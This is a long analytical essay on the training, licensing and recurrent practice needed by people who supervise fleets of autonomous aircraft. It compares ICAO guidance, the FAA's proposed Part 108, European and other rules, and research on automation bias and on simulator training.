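Two gaps in ICAO's list matter for supervisors of several aircraft. The list refers throughout to the state and flight path of a single aircraft. ICAO also expects remote pilots to intervene confidently when safety requires it, but the list has no matching entry for leaving correct automation alone. According to ICAO's *Approval of Amendment 6 to the PANS-TRG* (2018), an ICAO panel developed the list in 2016 for people who pilot an aircraft from a remote station.

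ICAO's list for flight dispatchers, in the same 2020 document, fits the fleet part of the job better. Dispatchers plan flights, monitor them and help to decide on diversions without flying the aircraft. ICAO expects them to adjust operations when resources change, share out work and recognise when they are overloaded. A supervisor of autonomous aircraft needs the same skills, but has no captain on board who can see a storm ahead and reject the plan, as an airliner's captain can.

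ICAO lists manual control as a separate skill for aeroplane pilots but not for remote pilots. However, in a line on automation, it still expects a remote pilot to be able to control an aircraft with degraded automation using only its attitude, speed and thrust. The pilot would have to choose how far to raise the nose and how much power to apply, which is impossible at a station that accepts only routes, headings and altitudes. ICAO added "if applicable", so a regulator could drop the requirement for such aircraft.

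ICAO's *Annex 1 — Personnel Licensing* (2022) is less flexible. It covers remote pilots on international flights under instrument rules, and its list of required knowledge suits supervisors well because it includes data links, detecting traffic and handovers. But trainees must also gain experience across the aircraft's "entire operating envelope", including, for some categories of aircraft, recovery from upsets such as a stall. A supervisor without flight controls can learn why an aircraft stalls but can't practise recovering it. This requirement comes from the commercial pilot licence, on which ICAO modelled the remote pilot licence. ICAO also requires trainees to operate a multi-engine aircraft after it loses some of its power, but a supervisor could do this without hand flying, by choosing a landing site within reach.

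In *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS*, a briefing on the later NASA report, Sadler, Scheff and Chandarana (2024) revise the list of skills drone pilots need. They replace manual flight control with "automation management", and navigation with managing several aircraft. Dropping navigation goes too far, because a supervisor can't judge a GPS failure without understanding navigation. But NASA Langley's course still had trainees demonstrate manual control from the ground station during live flights. That makes sense for a drone that accepts manual commands, but a supervisor who can't send such commands to an air taxi would gain at most a better feel for how aircraft move.

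### Supervisors who have never flown

Routine work gives supervisors plenty of practice at talking to controllers and reading the weather, but very little at diagnosing faults or choosing among emergency plans. It isn't yet clear how often they will need each skill. A subgroup of NASA's working group is developing simulations to estimate when people must intervene, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations*.

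Instructors made Langley's trainees explain each step of a procedure and the reason for it. Some of the most confident trainees, often those who had flown most recently and frequently, skipped steps and had a shallow or mistaken understanding of certain systems. Trainees who went two or three weeks between sessions had often forgotten part of the earlier material. These are observations more than findings, because there were only five trainees and no objective measure of performance. Still, they suggest that a supervisor could complete hundreds of normal flights without learning why the procedures work.

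Former pilots can use what they learned by flying. They have felt wind push an aircraft off course and seen how much height it loses in a turn, so they may recognise an implausible reading before they can explain it. A supervisor who has never flown has to get this knowledge from lessons, simulators and the screen. Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators applies more strongly here, because some companies may never have had a first generation who controlled these aircraft by hand.

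Some new supervisors may not realise that they need professional aviation knowledge. ICAO's *Training and Education General Recommendations* warns that this may be true of remote pilots.

There is some evidence that supervisors do not need a pilot's background. Scheff and colleagues spoke to police and fire services and found that many of their drone operators had never been traditional pilots. They suggested that technical aptitude and adaptability may matter more than aviation experience in some roles. But many of these operators had flown drones for fun, so they had controlled an aircraft by hand, and they were not responsible for passengers. Their example better supports hiring people without cockpit experience than hiring people who have never controlled any aircraft.

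Manual flying experience probably matters least for faults that have a clear alert and a written procedure. A supervisor can learn to respond to a lost link without knowing how to land an aeroplane. Manual experience is likely to matter more when the readings conflict and no procedure fits. ICAO expects remote pilots to create their own solutions in such cases, which means reasoning from how aircraft, weather and air traffic behave. The software's designers are also least likely to have foreseen these cases, so instructors will have trouble writing exercises for them.

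## Must a supervisor be a licensed pilot?

Pilot training covers the weather, airspace and radio work that supervisors do every day, but much of it is hand flying, which many supervisors will never do. The FAA has proposed letting people oversee drones beyond visual line of sight without a pilot certificate, the American term for a licence. Critics think this standard is too low for a job that affects other people's safety. Neither side has much direct evidence, because the experiments that compared pilots with non-pilots mostly tested skills other than supervision.

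### What the FAA proposed

The FAA (2025) published its proposed Part 108 rule in August 2025 and received more than a million comments. The final rule was still under review in early December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

Part 108 would create two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of a company's drone flights and the competence of its staff. A flight coordinator would oversee the drones in flight and intervene if necessary. Wisk's supervisors do work that resembles the coordinator's, despite their title. According to the FAA's fact sheet, neither job would require a pilot certificate.

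Part 107, the existing rule for small drones, requires anyone at the controls to hold a remote pilot certificate or be under the direct supervision of someone who does. That supervisor must be able to take direct control immediately, according to the text Rupprecht Law reproduces.

The FAA explained the change in the proposal's preamble, which DroneXL (2025) quotes. It said that the pilot in a cockpit keeps the flight safe, but drones have no pilot on board and their makers increasingly rely on technology for safety, so "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". The agency also argued that Part 107 requires a test because most of its users are individuals and hobbyists who may not know the rules, and because small drones depend heavily on hand flying. Under Part 108, software would do most of the flying, and the company would have to ensure its staff were competent.

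This reasoning is convincing about hand flying but less so about the rest of the job. People who intervene less often do not necessarily face easier decisions when they do, and Bainbridge argued that the decisions may well be harder.

According to DroneXL, a drone would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions called for one, and those instructions would also determine whether one person could oversee several drones. There is little reason to license someone to watch a drone that is safe with nobody watching. But if the instructions require a coordinator because the software can't handle certain problems, safety depends partly on the coordinator's competence, which someone has to check.

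### Who should check competence?

Some of the opposition comes from within the drone industry. DroneUp "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot's role and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term that falls short of established standards. Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, describes the coordinator as much like a traditional pilot in command, but without the certification. It also notes that airline dispatchers, who don't fly the aircraft either, need certification and 200 hours of training. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette draws on her experience as a licensed dispatcher to call for more accountability from anyone who makes operational decisions.

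Airline dispatchers are a good comparison because they influence a flight's safety only from a desk, and the FAA requires them to be licensed but not to be pilots. However, a dispatcher shares responsibility for a flight that may carry hundreds of passengers, while many Part 108 drones would carry a small package. The comparison is closer for the largest drones the proposal allows, which could weigh 1,320 pounds.

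Pilot unions and associations also want certificates, or at least a common standard of competence. But FLYING Magazine's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that AOPA, the Air Line Pilots Association and other groups objected chiefly to giving drones right of way over some crewed aircraft and to weak requirements for detecting other traffic. A better-qualified coordinator would do little to solve either problem if the ground station did not show the other aircraft.

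Supporters think the company should be responsible. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this better reflects how companies manage large drone programmes. The company chooses the aircraft, the screens, the staffing and the number of drones per person, none of which a coordinator can change during a shift. For riskier flights, the FAA would examine the company's plans before approving it and require a training programme and a formal safety management system.

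Supporters also want a system that can grow. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry association AUVSI, says that the current patchwork of waivers and exemptions has limited the industry's growth. Drone U's *Part 108* recommends authorising organisations instead of certifying each pilot, with credentials suited to each role. Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment hosted by the Heritage Foundation, argues that the proposal already has strong safety margins and enough redundancy to keep the risk to crewed aircraft low.

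Leaving responsibility with companies works only if they train people properly or the FAA notices when they don't. Gan and Gan's model suggests that even a careful company might let its people's skill decline. At Nogales, Customs and Border Protection failed to ensure that a partly trained pilot had his instructor beside him. But a pilot's licence would not have stopped the console from freezing or taught him how it worked.

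CSIS supports Part 108 but warns that the FAA will need enough inspectors and enforcement powers. If the agency cannot inspect companies often, a common examination for coordinators would be a useful safeguard because it would set a minimum standard even at companies with poor training. It would also make it easier for coordinators to take their qualification to a new employer.

### The separate complaint about manual control

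Part 108 would also rule out designs that a person flies by hand. A coordinator could change speed, altitude or heading with buttons, knobs or a touchscreen, but not with a stick, pedals, a throttle or the hand controller that hobbyists use. The FAA proposed to end the waivers that now let Part 107 pilots fly beyond visual line of sight, so a pilot who inspects pipelines with a hand-flown drone would have no obvious way to do so at long range.

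A later DroneXL article (2025) set out a proposal to keep most of Part 108 for autonomous drones and add low-risk flights under a certificated remote pilot, who would fly by hand or use simple programmed routes. Drone U accepts flights without pilot certificates but wants pilots or supervisors to keep a manual override for degraded conditions.

A manual override is easier to justify for an inspection pilot, who stays in practice by flying by hand every day. A coordinator who took manual control in an emergency after a year of watching delivery drones would be in the position Bainbridge described, out of practice and facing a fault already under way. The coordinator would also need a camera view and a data link good enough for hand flying, which might be missing in the conditions that called for an override. An override would therefore make a coordinator more useful only if the company also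 paid for regular practice, and the FAA would then have a stronger reason to test flying skill.

### Heavier aircraft and passengers

Part 108 would not allow drones to carry people, as DLA Piper (2025) notes, so it does not settle who may supervise an air taxi. To get ICAO's remote pilot licence, which is for international flights, applicants must demonstrate competence and pass the same class of medical assessment that ICAO requires of air traffic controllers.

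European rules divide drone flights by risk. In the middle category, called "specific", the operator assesses the risks and the national authority approves the operation, including what its remote pilots must know. In the highest category, called "certified", the rules provide for licensed remote pilots where applicable. That category includes carrying people and flying large drones over crowds.

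Europe and the United States disagree less than the dispute over Part 108 suggests. Many package deliveries would fall into Europe's middle category, where a remote pilot needs approved training but not necessarily a conventional pilot's licence. The two approaches differ most for heavy drones over crowded places. Europe bases its requirements mainly on how much harm a flight could do, while the FAA argues against requiring certificates because the software does so much of the flying. The European approach is easier to defend if the software sometimes needs help, because good automation reduces how often it needs help but does not make a crash less harmful.

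Neither approach fits Wisk's plan well. Carrying passengers would put it in Europe's highest category, but its supervisors would have no flight controls, and ICAO's training requirements still assume some hand flying. A regulator could keep the medical and knowledge requirements and replace the flying test with a test on the actual ground station. Someone who had never been a pilot could then earn a supervisor's licence.

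### Do pilots do better?

The US Air Force had reason to study this question because moving experienced pilots from cockpits to drones is expensive. In *Impact of Prior Flight Experience on Learning Predator UAV Operator Skills* (2002), Schreiber, Lyon and colleagues compared seven groups as they learned to fly a simulated Predator. Some participants had never flown, some had flown different kinds of crewed aircraft, and some already flew the Predator.

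The people with no flying experience did significantly worse than every other group, and the Predator pilots did significantly better. The groups in between performed about equally, despite differences in the type and amount of their experience. Some experience with an aircraft that handles similarly helped, but more of it brought no clear further gain. The researchers tested control of the aircraft by stick and rudder, not radio communication or airspace management. Their result is therefore good evidence for giving Predator pilots some flying experience, but weak evidence about a coordinator who does not control the aircraft with a stick.

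*Operator Selection for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (McKinley, McIntire and Funke, 2011) tested whether video-game players could replace pilots. The study gave eight tasks to 30 people, divided into pilots, experienced gamers and a comparison group. The gamers were best at finding, identifying and tracking targets, averaging 594 points, against 563 for the pilots and 568 for the comparison group. In a simulated drone landing, gamers and pilots performed similarly and both beat the comparison group. The average errors in following the descent path were 41 for gamers, 30 for pilots and 57 for the comparison group.

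Pilots did better than the other two groups when they had to manage several things at once. In a fuel-management task, their average error was less than half that of the gamers and about 40 per cent below that of the comparison group. This result is the most relevant to supervision, because a supervisor also has to divide attention between systems that need occasional correction. But the three groups averaged only ten people each. People who become pilots may also have been better at such tasks before they learned to fly, in which case a company could select for that ability directly instead of requiring flight training.

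Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) studied a task closer to a supervisor's job in *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Operators' Accuracy and Confidence of Decisions*. Sixty people, including professional pilots, private pilots and gamers, made 21 decisions during a simulated civilian cargo flight. The decisions carried three levels of danger, and people became less accurate and less confident as the danger rose. Professional pilots and gamers were the most confident, and the gamers' confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right at every level of danger.

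A supervisor must decide whether to overrule the software, and one who is confidently wrong may override a correct decision. The experiment gives no reason to think that only professional pilots can make such judgements. But it covered a single flight, so it could not show who would stay careful after hundreds of flights without a fault.

Military experience offers little evidence on whether supervisors need a licence. The Army used enlisted soldiers who were not qualified pilots to operate the Shadow, while the Air Force used trained pilots for the Predator. Human factors contributed to a smaller share of accidents with the Shadow than with the Predator, but the two aircraft had such different controls that this does not show pilots are worse. The comparison does suggest that a licence cannot make up for a badly designed ground station.

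A better experiment would give pilots and non-pilots the same training on the same ground station, then test them on faults that the software misses. Researchers would also have to retest both groups months later, because pilots might start ahead and then lose the advantage, or keep it only for problems that no procedure covers.

### What a licence could supply

The word "licence" covers several different checks. The table compares the US certificate for small drones, ICAO's licence and the Part 108 proposal.

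| | Part 107 certificate | ICAO remote pilot licence | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace knowledge | FAA written test | Test by the national authority | Company ensures it |
| Skill and judgement | No practical test | Practical demonstration | Company ensures it |
| Medical fitness | No medical certificate | Medical assessment | No medical certificate |
| Personal accountability | FAA can suspend the certificate | Authority can suspend the licence | No personal certificate to suspend |

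Extending the Part 107 certificate to coordinators would therefore add less than some critics imply. According to the preamble, the certificate requires a knowledge test but no skills test. Requiring it would still help, because knowledge of airspace and weather is easy to test and useful on every flight. A written test would also cost far less than flying lessons, so even a company that makes little profit on each delivery could afford it.

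Judgement is the hardest of the four to certify. Flying gives pilots practice at making decisions with real consequences, but flight hours are only an indirect sign of how well someone will supervise software. An examiner could learn more by showing the candidate conflicting readings on the ground station and asking what to do and why.

The case for medical checks depends on which condition worries the regulator. Suppose a supervisor has a 1 per cent chance a year of suddenly collapsing, or about one in 900,000 in any hour. If each of three aircraft needs help once in 10,000 hours, and a colleague always takes over within an hour, a collapse coincides with a need for help less than once in two billion hours on duty. These figures are invented, and a supervisor working alone would be a greater risk, but they suggest that sudden illness matters less than poor eyesight, sedating medicines or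 fatigue, which could impair a supervisor unnoticed for a whole shift. The FAA chose not to require medical certificates for small-drone pilots (Federal Register, 2016). Part 108 would at least limit working hours to 14 a day and 50 a week.

A supervisor who could lose a personal licence would also have a strong reason to refuse a fourth aircraft on a busy night, and a legal duty to cite if a manager objected. Without a licence, the supervisor depends more on the company's willingness to listen. But a licence could make it easier to blame the supervisor for problems the company created, so regulators would still need to hold the company responsible for workload and equipment.

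## What training, recent practice and checks do the rules require?

Only some supervisors will need a licence, but all will need training, practice and some check that they can still do the job. Most rules for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) set a standard for beginners and require much less afterwards. A supervisor can often stay qualified by taking a refresher course or logging a few hours of ordinary flights, without handling an emergency even in a simulator. Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators face stricter rules, but parts of those rules have the same weakness.

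### How the rules differ

Regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom tie most training requirements to the operation. Under EU Regulation 2019/947, a company can fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) by following a standard scenario, a ready-made set of conditions for lower-risk flights. Its remote pilots must pass a theory examination and complete practical training that includes abnormal situations. For other flights in Europe's middle risk category, the national authority sets the required competence case by case.

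The UK kept this regulation after leaving the EU and has since amended it. *OSO 16*, part of the UK Civil Aviation Authority's method for assessing drone risks, covers training crews to work together. Applicants declare that they meet the requirements and provide evidence, which the authority may assess in detail.

Canada and Australia put more of the requirement on the individual. Canada introduced a pilot certificate for lower-risk BVLOS flights in November 2025. Australia requires a remote pilot licence and a further examination. ICAO's Annex 1 requires approved training for its remote pilot licence but leaves recent-experience requirements to each country.

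The table compares these rules. The entries outside the United States describe them as they stood in late 2025.

| Rule | Initial training | Flight or simulator practice | Recency requirement | Recurrent test | Must pilots practise emergencies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Part 107 | Study for a written test | None | Online course every 24 months | No flight test | No |
| US, proposed Part 108 | Company training | 5 supervised hours on the make and model | 5 hours in 12 months | No national test | Company decides |
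| EU, standard BVLOS scenario | Theory examination | Practical training and assessment | No fixed hours | Theory test or refresher every 5 years | Yes, in initial training |
| UK | Depends on the authorisation | Depends on the authorisation | Depends on the authorisation | Depends on the authorisation | Depends on the authorisation |
| Canada, lower-risk BVLOS | 20 hours of ground school and an examination | Flight review | Refresher activity every 24 months | A refresher can replace a test | Flight review covers emergency procedures |
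| Australia | Licence course and BVLOS examination | Practical training and assessment | Licence does not expire | No national test | Yes, in initial training |
| ICAO, Annex 1 | Approved course | Practical training and assessment | Each country decides | Each country decides | Yes, in initial training |

A European remote pilot might practise responding to a lost data link during training and then have no legal duty to practise it again for years, unless the employer or the authority requires it. Setting requirements separately for each operation lets an authority demand more when an operation is dangerous. It also makes safety depend on whether the official reviewing the application notices that the company has planned no further practice.

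### The existing US refresher

Part 107 requires remote pilots to refresh their knowledge every 24 months. Since 2021 they have done this by taking a free online course instead of retaking the written test. The course covers emergency procedures, but a pilot can complete it without flying a drone or using a simulator.

This rule is meant for a simpler job than supervising a fleet. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* prohibits anyone from acting as remote pilot for more than one drone at a time. Companies need a waiver or another form of approval to have one person fly several drones, or to fly drones beyond visual line of sight, and the FAA can attach training conditions to that approval.

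### What Part 108 would require

Part 108 would replace many of these individual approvals. The FAA sent the final version to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026. Ryan reports that it was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress. Harrison (2026) pointed out in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the contents were not public, so the final requirements may differ from the proposed ones.

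*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) says companies would have to give all operations staff up-to-date training on the regulations, the aircraft's limits, and safe flight over people and in controlled airspace. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes this as a shift from licensing individuals to recurrent training for each role.

The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) calls the training requirements reasonable for staff with aviation tasks but unnecessary for people who load packages, who it says don't need to learn airspace classes. Other critics think the people who oversee flights would get too little training. DroneXL (2025) quotes Pilot Institute's warning that companies could develop "minimal training programs", since these coordinators would face no standard test.

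The only fixed amounts of practice are small. According to Pilot Institute, a flight coordinator would need five hours on the particular make and model, supervised by a qualified coordinator or the operations supervisor, and then five hours in every 12 calendar months. DroneXL argues that pilots who fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) by hand should have ten hours on each model, gained while they can still see the drone.

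Five hours of coordinating is very different practice from five hours of hand flying, because a coordinator might give hardly any commands on a quiet day.

DroneUp wants the training to match an existing US rule, section 135.619(f), which covers people who monitor air ambulance helicopters from a control centre. These staff need at least 80 hours of initial training and 40 hours a year after that, and must pass knowledge and practical tests. Like the comparison with airline dispatchers, this one fits the heaviest drones better than small delivery drones, because each helicopter carries a crew and often a patient.

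### How many aircraft per coordinator?

Part 108 would not set a single maximum number of drones per coordinator. According to Nilsson, a company could not give a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The manufacturer would publish a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its operating instructions, and the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency would evaluate case by case any proposals to fly several drones.

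Including emergencies is sensible, but the answer depends heavily on which ones the company considers. Suppose each drone develops a problem once in 100 flight hours, and each problem takes six minutes to resolve. While a coordinator deals with one problem, the chance that another drone develops one is about 0.9 per cent with ten drones and about 9 per cent with 100. A company could plan for such overlaps by keeping a spare coordinator on duty.

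These figures are valid only if problems occur independently. A sudden storm or the failure of a shared data service could affect every drone at once, leaving the coordinator with 100 problems. The limit should therefore depend on the worst shared event that the software can't handle by itself. It should also reflect a coordinator's skill after months of quiet shifts, because a ratio that is safe just after training may be too high a year later.

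### Permits and certificates

Part 108 would require a permit for companies with smaller or lower-risk operations, and an operating certificate for those with larger, heavier or faster drones, or bigger fleets. The FAA could issue permits promptly. Only companies that need a certificate would undergo a thorough review beforehand and have to set up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

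A permit would last 24 months, while a certificate would stay valid as long as the operator kept meeting the requirements. Permit holders would have to train their staff, but most would not need the formal programme that certificate holders would have to develop. Agricultural operators would need a training programme even with a permit.

Permits are for smaller operators, but the fleet limit depends on the type of work. A package delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones, each weighing up to 55 pounds, while an aerial survey company could have only 25. NBAA objects that a company using 30 drones to inspect towers on its own land might need a certificate, even though its flights would endanger few people. NBAA would rather divide operators by how complex their missions are.

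For supervision, the number of drones per coordinator matters more than the size of the fleet. A company with ten coordinators watching ten drones each and a company with two coordinators watching fifty each both have 100 drones and could fall under the same permit, but their coordinators have very different jobs. If a company wanted one person to watch fifty drones, its training would merit a closer look, whatever its fleet size.

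### Stricter rules for pilots and reactor operators

Section 121.439 of the federal aviation regulations requires a US airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Those made in an approved simulator can count. Pilots who miss this minimum must make three more take-offs and landings under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. This rule requires no emergency practice from other pilots.

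Airlines test pilots on emergencies separately. A captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and complete either another check or simulator training every six months. The FAA rule *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) added stall recovery to simulator training and required airlines to provide remedial training.

The US requirement of three landings in 90 days is low. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study landed about three times as often, yet they flew less precisely than their short-haul colleagues. The rule keeps the least practised pilots out of the cockpit, but a pilot who meets it may still be rusty.

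Like supervisors of autonomous aircraft, reactor operators spend most of their shifts watching a system that runs steadily, and automatic systems can shut the plant down without them. In 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 55 required operators to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who fell short had to complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator before returning to the job alone.

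Because those shifts could all be uneventful, the rule also required operators to pass an annual operating test showing that they could handle the plant, including when it malfunctioned. They took a comprehensive written examination at least every two years and trained continuously between examinations. The standard training programme listed events to practise, some every year, such as a loss of coolant, and others every two years. Operators could use a simulator to practise any they had not handled at the plant. A plant could use a different programme if the regulator approved it.

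A delivery drone doesn't need the same precautions as a reactor, and a small company could not afford them. The comparison is useful because the nuclear rule requires separate checks of an operator's time on the job and ability to handle a fault.

### One coordinator's year

Suppose a coordinator works 200 eight-hour shifts a year, four a week, and always oversees ten delivery drones. That is 1,600 hours on duty and 16,000 flight hours. If a drone needs a difficult decision from the coordinator once in 8,000 flight hours, the coordinator should expect to make two a year. Suppose both come in February this year, when one drone loses its data link and another's landing site is blocked, and nothing else goes wrong until December.

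The table applies each rule to that year, as if the airline and reactor rules covered drones.

| Rule | When the coordinator meets it | Emergencies the coordinator must handle to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107 refresher | After one online course every two years | None |
| Proposed Part 108 recency | Five hours into the first shift | None |
| Airline recency | Within a few deliveries, every 90 days | None |
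| Reactor operators' minimum shifts | In the second week of each quarter | None |
| Reactor operators' annual test | On the day of the test | Several, simulated |

By December the coordinator has logged 320 times the hours that Part 108 would require, but has not made a difficult decision for ten months. Many coordinators would get even less practice. If difficult decisions come at random, about one in seven coordinators would make none all year.

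A colleague who returned from a year's leave and spent four hours in a simulator, handling a dozen different emergencies, would be an hour short of the requirement even if simulator time counted, and could not work. Yet the colleague might well be the better person to have on duty in an emergency that afternoon. The colleague would also have weaknesses that the hours are meant to prevent, such as having forgotten the screens or missed a change in procedure. Ordinary hours are useful practice for ordinary work, so a rule that ignored them would also be a mistake.

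The final rule also needs to settle how to count hours of experience. If a coordinator watches ten drones for half an hour, that could count as half an hour or as five hours. The proposal ties experience to a make and model, but a software update can change how a drone avoids traffic or chooses a landing site without changing the model. A coordinator could then meet the recent-experience requirement and still wrongly predict what the aircraft will do.

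### What could a rule count instead?

A recency rule could list the decisions that a coordinator must have made within a set period. For example, it could require each coordinator to have dealt with a lost link, a false position reading and a blocked landing site in the past three months, in flight or in a simulator. Simulator practice would have to count, because otherwise coordinators near the deadline would have a reason to intervene in flights that were going well.

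Regulators like counting hours partly because hours are easy to verify, but inspectors could verify events too. Under the proposal, companies would keep records of training and of the staff assigned to each flight, and would report unplanned landings and losses of control or communication. The FAA could combine this information to estimate how long each coordinator had gone without dealing with a serious problem.

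Companies could reasonably object to the cost of two simulator days a year. The training would take up only 1 per cent of this coordinator's shifts, but a company with three coordinators would also have to build or rent the simulator. A rule could require less of companies whose drones are light and can land safely without help. For other companies, an annual test is probably too infrequent if their coordinators forget emergency skills as quickly as Tatel's estimates suggest medical staff do.

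## Which kinds of training keep a supervisor ready?

The value of required simulator sessions depends on what happens in them. The methods best supported by experiments are letting people experience automation failures and giving them emergencies they cannot predict. Both improved performance, but the researchers tested people within hours of the training, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last through months of quiet shifts.

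### Experiencing a failure

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid then missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the others.

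In the test later that day, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice in time, against 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures in practice. The next time the aid missed a fault, the two groups did about equally well. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one failure on the job as the others had from two in training, but a first failure in training can't hurt anyone.

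The lesson did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had experienced failures during training did no better than the rest, because they had learned to watch the system when the aid gave no alarm but not to doubt its advice. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. People then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. A supervisor therefore needs to experience both kinds of failure, for example a battery fault that triggers no alert and a badly chosen landing site.

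This training is aimed at trust, but a larger experiment with 88 students suggests that it does not work by making people distrust the automation. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of a session and everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one.

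Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not decline as trust returned. Students who had seen the early failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent for the others, and the difference lasted the whole two hours. A supervisor should trust a reliable aircraft and still check its readings, so this result would be close to ideal if the difference also lasted for months.

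### What training does not remove

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These experiments are consistent with that if "prevented" means eliminated. Every student had been told that the aid could be wrong, and some still followed its wrong advice. Experiencing failures made people check more and reduced their errors, but only for the kind of failure they had experienced. The experiments provide weaker evidence on the value of warnings, because every group was warned.

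More checking would not have prevented all of the errors either. Of the 11 students in the larger experiment who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings and five had opened them all. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen, including three who said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway.

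A record of clicks or eye movements would make those five look like careful supervisors. Instructors should therefore check whether trainees looked at a reading and also ask them what it was and what it implied.

People who can diagnose faults without help may also be readier to challenge an aid, plausibly because they are quicker to see when it is wrong. In the larger experiment, students had to pass a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand before taking part. Of those with no experience of failures, 20 per cent followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 74 per cent in the smaller experiment. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the test may not be the reason for the gap.

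### Giving a task back for ten minutes

Brief returns to manual control mainly remedy inattention. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants did the same three tasks as in the 1993 gauge experiments and detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then managed the gauges manually for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more failures than participants whose gauges stayed automated throughout.

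The improvement appeared whether the researchers returned the task to everyone in a group or only those who had been monitoring poorly. It continued into the rest of the experiment, which was only 40 minutes.

Other experiments suggest that it matters which task people get back. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues switched the steering between manual and automatic while participants also monitored an automated system. In the first experiment, the switches depended on how engaged each person was, as estimated from brain activity. This did not significantly improve performance, although people prone to complacency understood the situation better. In the second, participants who could turn on the automation themselves managed resources worse and reported a higher workload than people who received the same switches without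 choosing them.

Parasuraman and colleagues had participants manually perform the task whose automation would later fail, while Bailey and colleagues had them perform a different one. That may explain why monitoring improved only in the first study. It is also a reason to doubt that occasional hand flying would make a supervisor better at noticing a bad battery estimate.

A supervisor with no flight controls could still practice making some of the decisions usually left to the software. Once a shift, the control station could hide its preferred alternative landing site for one aircraft and prompt the supervisor to choose one, based on the aircraft's remaining energy and the state of each site. It would then show both answers. The software would keep working in the background, so a slow or wrong answer would not endanger the flight. Casner and colleagues similarly suggested that pilots work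 out the next step before the computer takes it, but a scheduled prompt would not depend on the supervisor's initiative.

### Emergencies that nobody announces

Pilots in a conventional simulator check often know which emergency is coming and can prepare their response. In 2013, Casner and colleagues reported that when familiar emergencies came unexpectedly, airline pilots responded more slowly and had trouble applying procedures they had learned.

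In a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology, twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a light twin-engined aircraft for about half an hour. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated each kind several times before moving to the next. The other ten got the same kinds of failure in mixed order, with changes in timing, wind and the affected side, and had to work out what had gone wrong.

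All 20 pilots then faced an unfamiliar combination of failures. One engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots whose training had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten whose training had been predictable. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control. The unpredictable group had been slower to identify failures during training, so an instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly the sessions went would probably have chosen the predictable one.

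Unpredictable training helped pilots solve a new problem that drew on what they had practised. It did not clearly help with a false airspeed reading, which involved different principles. The two groups took about the same time to identify that fault. Surprise alone therefore doesn't teach people to handle every fault. To learn to recognise a false position, supervisors need to practise with false positions in several forms. The experiment was small, and it tested pilots who flew by hand, right after training.

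Four half-days of training spread evenly over the year are likely to keep a supervisor readier than two consecutive full days, provided that half a day is long enough to restore the skill. If people lose half of a skill every six months, someone who trains once a year has 25 per cent left just before the next session, while someone who trains every three months has 71 per cent.

### Test faults during real shifts

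Simulator sessions can't show how closely a supervisor watches on an ordinary night months later. Airport security measures this kind of attention on the job by adding a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, recording whether the screener flags it, and then telling the screener it was a test. A control station could likewise show a false reading for one aircraft and record how long the supervisor takes to question it.

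Test faults would target attention by giving supervisors a reason to look at the readings. The chimes that Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried, by contrast, carried no information about the mission and did not improve performance. Test faults would also provide a detection rate for each supervisor, which accident records cannot. A supervisor who caught 45 of 50 test faults in a year would have a detection rate of 90 per cent, with an uncertainty range of about 78 to 97 per cent.

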